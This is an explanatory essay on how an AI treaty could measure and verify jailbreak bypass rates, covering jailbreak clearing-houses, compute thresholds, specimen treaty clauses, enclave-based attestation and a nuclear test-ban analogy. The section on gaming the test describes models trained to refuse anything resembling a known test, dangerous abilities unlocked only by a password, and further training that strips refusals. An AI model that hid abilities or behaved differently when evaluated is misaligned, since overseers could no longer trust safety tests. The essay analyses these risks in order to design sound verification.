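In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearing-house for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade every report by the same rules with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave the developers time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would pay the finder from a company-supported fund, help the finder publish, and release statistics on each model.

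Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July, university researchers had already released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

CNAS would give much of this work to the government. Before officials chose a response, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. In June, those steps would have addressed the main dispute. A first comparison can be quick, since Anthropic had checked the Amazon results against GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be judging the evidence for the department's own export controls. An independent clearing-house would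 avoid that conflict of interest.

Neither plan would prevent a repeat of June 12 unless the government also agreed to wait for the assessment. An official who has just received a report could still order a shutdown within 90 minutes, because an embargo only stops researchers from publishing. Developers who expect that response may share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models.

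The clearing-house's statistics would cover how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are, and how long the developer takes to fix them. The number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how well they are paid, so it would not be a bypass rate. A popular model with a generous bounty could attract more reports than a less robust one that nobody tests. Repair times are easier to interpret, provided someone other than the developer confirms that the fixes work.

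## What would a treaty need, and could another state check it?

In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, a government and a company subject to its laws could not agree on what the jailbreak had shown, and rival states would find it even harder to agree. Draft AI treaties have mostly avoided this problem by limiting something other than a bypass rate.

### What the proposed treaties count

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Government institutes such as Britain's AISI would evaluate and red-team any model above the threshold during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure that development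 paused.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored building. The main aim is to postpone, possibly for decades, AI that is smarter than people at every mental task.

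The chips make this limit checkable. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 would take a little over three weeks. A state that wanted to break the limit quickly would therefore need many expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

Scholefield and colleagues repeat an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find the chips, suppliers can withhold them, and an engineer can calculate how many operations they performed. Tests of a model's behaviour are much less settled. A small change to a prompt can change the score, and AISI has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Under the conditional treaty, a number therefore determines which models need an audit, and the auditors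 judge the outcome.

States would still have to agree on a compute limit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest limits anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation after the first stage of training. Any limit would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Under one proposal, the parties would meet every year to review the limit, while other researchers suggest doing so every couple of months.

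### What governments have promised so far

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

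*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies accepted in December for these steps. They are to hire the auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the four layers nor the list of deadlines includes a maximum bypass rate. A company could put one in its internal standards, but other companies would not have to adopt it.

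Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek this before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for the compact. Under the two that concern safeguards, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The announcement gives no bypass rate, but AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so a standard adopted there could reach further than the accord, which only American companies have signed.

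### A specimen clause

Suppose that negotiators did want to limit bypass rates, and began with one sentence:

> No party shall permit the deployment of an AI system with a bypass rate above 0.1%.

This fails all six requirements for a treaty-grade number.

1. The clause doesn't define the rate. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from under 0.01%, for harassment in ordinary conversations, to 94.2%, for biology prompts chosen for their strength. The clause also sets no attempt budget, and enough tries can turn a 0.1% chance into a likely success.
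2. It makes no allowance for measurement error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a system that never gave a harmful one would still score ten times the limit.
3. No test can show that a party has complied. About 3,000 failures in a row would put one fixed attack below 0.1%, but a stronger attack might exist.
4. A second laboratory might get a different result, and the institutes' joint tests give little idea of how different.
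5. The result could soon be out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch, and a newly published jailbreak could push a system over the limit overnight.
6. It gives developers a strong reason to cheat, because a failed test would keep a product off the market, and it contains nothing to stop them.

The word "deployment" is also a problem. The clause would either ban versions such as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design, or need an exemption for trusted users. The parties would then have to agree on whom to trust, and armed forces would probably want the same exemption. If the clause covered altered copies, it would also rule out almost any capable open-weight model.

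Negotiators could repair much of this with a longer clause:

> Before deployment, inspectors shall send the complete system 25,500 different requests, once each. The requests shall be drawn at random from a sealed collection and altered using attacks from an agreed list. Specialists shall read every answer that the judge flags. The system passes if no more than 17 answers give prohibited help, as the annex defines it.

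A larger test that allows some successes protects honest developers as well as the public. Under a simpler rule of 3,000 requests and no successes, a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 78% of the time. With 25,500 independent requests and up to 17 successes allowed, that system would pass about 90% of the time, and a system right at the limit would pass about 5% of the time.

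The longer clause defines the rate, removes most false alarms, and gives another laboratory instructions to follow. But it limits only how often the listed attacks succeed on the first try, and a developer could train its system to resist exactly those. Letting inspectors invent their own attacks would make the test more realistic but harder to reproduce.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

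A developer could give inspectors a well-guarded system and sell a weaker one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how to rule this out with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash. If the hash of the tested weights matches the hash of the weights in the data centre, the weights are the same.

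The developer could still lie about the hash, so the calculation has to run where the developer can't interfere with it. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs its results with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype around such an enclave. It works as follows:

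1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the auditor encrypts the test, and both load their files into the enclave.
2. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, so neither side sees the other's files.
3. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and a public log stores the statement.
4. When someone later uses the model inside an enclave, the chip can sign a similar statement that the reply came from the audited model.

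The prototype ran a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI server, and cost about 48 times as much per token. At 500 tokens each, the 25,500 answers in the specimen clause would take one such machine about 80 days and cost about $740. A leading model would be far too large for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues think that a finished version using AI chips with built-in enclaves might cost only about five times as much as ordinary use.

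The prototype can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the full one, but a treaty with a limit of 0.1% would need much stronger evidence that both refuse the same requests.

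Inspectors would also have to check the classifiers and the rest of the system. Developers adjust these often, and every change produces a new hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the system in use differs only slightly from the tested one. That would give little assurance that the bypass rate is still the same, since a few hundred steps of further training can remove a model's refusals.

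A developer could install the right classifier but switch it off for some customers. To check for this, inspectors could choose past conversations at random, run them through the classifier again in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the developer's records. If the developer had skipped the classifier in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works only if the records cover every conversation. A state could hide a copy of the model by leaving it out of the records, so inspectors would also need to know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart consider keeping the weights in a few closely monitored buildings the most promising approach.

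Hostile states are the hardest case for all these methods. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a government's attempts to break in, and that Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that no hardware control is safe from a major power with unrestricted physical access to the chip. It concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious work. An emergency programme for a few important data centres might take about one year.

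Harack and colleagues recommend combining independent checks. If a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, the chance of beating both is 1%. But one weakness might defeat both checks, as when a state secretly controls the building and can tamper with both the chips and the security cameras.

Less technical methods are available now. Foreign inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, and whistleblowers or interviews could reveal a second, weaker version of the model. These methods need no new chips, but they require states to let foreigners near some of their most valuable technology.

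### Secrets on both sides

A state that tests another state's model also has secrets to protect, especially the jailbreaks it plans to use. If the developer sees them, it can block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The developer's government might also use them against models in the inspecting state. An enclave helps because it hides the prompts from the developer.

However, the tested state then has to run a foreign program on its model without knowing what the program does. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which might reveal a weakness in the tested state's armed forces. A test of biology safeguards could similarly reveal what that state's scientists know.

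Harack and colleagues suggest several partial solutions. Experts from neutral states could read the test. The inspecting state could publish a hash of the test, so that it couldn't quietly swap in a different one, and the tested state could then run its own checks on the test. The tested state could also refuse a test, though refusing an obviously harmless one would look suspicious. They don't claim to have solved the problem, since someone also has to check the program that checks the test.

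An enclave that releases only one number is a particular problem for a bypass test. A developer that learns only that its system scored 0.4% can't tell whether the judge made mistakes or repair the weakness. The inspectors would have to show at least some of the successful attacks to someone, perhaps a neutral panel bound to secrecy. Human red-teaming is also hard to run in an enclave, because the testers choose each attack after reading the last answer. Scher and Thiergart note that these more flexible tests make it much harder to specify in advance which code may run and what the inspectors may see.

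### How a party could game the test

The simplest way to cheat is to train the model on the test questions. Harack and colleagues recommend publishing the testing software but keeping the questions secret, with each major state holding a set that it never shows anyone. Keeping the questions secret makes results harder to reproduce, and using them can expose them to the developer. When inspectors test a model through the developer's own service, their prompts pass through the developer's computers and may stay in its logs, so the inspectors would need new questions for every round.

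A developer could also make its system respond differently to tests than to ordinary use. It might apply stricter filters to the inspectors' accounts, or train the model to refuse anything that resembles a known test. Harack and colleagues discuss a related trick, in which a dangerous ability stays hidden unless the user enters a password. They warn that tests may not detect the ability, and that even experts with full access might miss it. A state could use the same trick to show inspectors a model that refuses everything, while giving its own hackers the password.

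Testing from anonymous accounts would show whether a company gives inspectors' known accounts special treatment. If an attack worked on 0.1% of requests from the known accounts and 3% from anonymous ones, 1,000 requests from each group would produce about 1 success and 30 successes respectively, too large a difference to be chance. The treaty would have to permit these tests, since they break most companies' terms of use. The tests would not detect a secret password that bypasses the model's refusals, because the anonymous testers wouldn't know it either.

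A developer that can choose its evaluator may be able to report a misleadingly low bypass rate without falsifying any results. Suppose a system's true bypass rate is 2%, and results from different evaluators vary around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the developer hires five evaluators and publishes only the lowest result, the published rate will average about 0.8%. The parties could prevent this by registering every test before it starts and assigning evaluators by lot.

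Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors. In a *Schellman CEO* opinion piece about the accord, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the question is fair. Scholefield and colleagues propose accrediting private auditors and reserving the most sensitive tests for government institutes. But they note that an institute may get the necessary access and security clearance only for models built in its own country, in which case each state would have to accept a rival's report on the rival's own companies.

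Both sides would also have reasons to misreport what they find. Under a strict limit, a developer could lose its right to deploy because it searched for jailbreaks more thoroughly than others did. Its government might also prefer not to know about the jailbreaks if the company mattered to its economy or armed forces. The inspecting state could exaggerate its findings to hold back a competitor. A treaty could reduce these temptations by treating developers more leniently for weaknesses they report promptly than for ones they conceal, and by requiring accusers to demonstrate the attack to neutral experts.

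### A lesson from nuclear testing

States have disagreed about a number in a treaty before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons. The limit was clear, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from earthquake sensors thousands of kilometres away.

Seismologists relate the magnitude *m* of the shock to the yield *Y* by a formula of the form

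*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakened seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site did. Applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests therefore made them look too large. If *b* is 0.8 and the assumed value of *a* is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A permitted test of 150 kilotons would then look like a violation of about 355.

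In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the estimates were biased. The two governments responded by improving the measurements. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site from close range. In June 1990 they signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

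Some of this applies to AI. A bypass test can also have a systematic error that makes a compliant party appear to violate the treaty, and the parties could look for that error together. The nearest equivalent to the 1988 explosions would be for both sides to test a reference system with a known number of planted harmful answers.

However, measuring a bypass rate differs from measuring the yield of a nuclear test in several ways. Each explosion had one true yield, however skilled the observers were, whereas a system's worst-case bypass rate depends on attacks that people may not have invented yet. The rock under a test site stays the same for centuries, so a correction for it remains valid, but a developer can change a classifier in an afternoon. Other states can also detect shock waves from a large explosion without the testing state's cooperation, but they have no such signal of how a model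 behaves inside a foreign data centre.

### What a treaty could require instead

Compute limits would be easier to verify, at least while advanced training needs thousands of chips. But they control how powerful new models become, not how well developers guard them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI, including models whose safeguards testers have broken. A strict limit would also stop a great deal of harmless research. Someone who mainly fears losing control of a superintelligent system may accept that loss, but compute limits are a poor way to stop criminals from misusing existing chatbots.

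**Required testing** would make developers search seriously for weaknesses. A treaty could demand, for example, 2,000 hours of red-teaming by at least three outside teams that can see the classifiers' outputs and are allowed to report what they find. Inspectors could check the contracts and logs and interview the testers without agreeing on what counts as a single attempt. But an unskilled team can spend 2,000 hours and find nothing. To check a team's skill, inspectors could plant ten weaknesses in a test copy of the system. A team that found only three of them would probably miss many real ones too.

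**Repair deadlines** would apply once someone had reported a jailbreak. The developer might have 30 days to block it or restrict access, and inspectors could then repeat the attack and try variations on it. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique in the Amazon report, so a month seems reasonable for a narrow fix. A deadline gives people a reason to report weaknesses but doesn't make anyone look for them, so it would work best with required testing. Deadlines are also of little use for open-weight models.

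**Safety cases** could include factors that a bypass rate omits, such as how long attackers persist. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American regulator's goal of keeping the frequency of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can measure a risk that small by waiting for accidents, so engineers calculate it from how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. They have long records of those failures, but nobody has comparable records of how terrorists use AI. Two hostile states could defend very different estimates. A detailed safety case might also reveal information about weapons or security.

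**A trigger for consultation** would still use the bypass rate but attach a milder consequence to it. If inspectors measured a rate above an agreed level, the developer's government would have to explain the result, admit experts to repeat the test, and say what it planned to do. The parties to the test-ban treaty had a similar understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation but would not count as violations.

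This use suits the evidence better than a limit on deployment does, because tests are good at showing that a rate is too high. Suppose the trigger is 1% and an attack succeeds on 20 of 400 new requests, with experts confirming each success. The attack's true success rate on such requests is then above 3%, with 95% confidence. Discovering a stronger attack could not overturn that finding. The treaty would have to say that a result below the trigger is not proof of safety, or companies might advertise it as a certificate.

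Consultation can also fail. A government could talk for months while people went on using the jailbreak, or a rival could demand talks over every minor finding. Adding a repair deadline to the trigger would limit the delay, and requiring the complaining state to demonstrate the attack to neutral experts would discourage trivial complaints.

States would not have to settle all of this at once. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, treaties that begin with general duties and leave the details to later protocols, as the United Nations climate convention did. A convention on AI could start with testing, reporting and repair, then add a numerical standard for bypass rates once laboratories in different countries had shown that they get consistent results when testing the same system.
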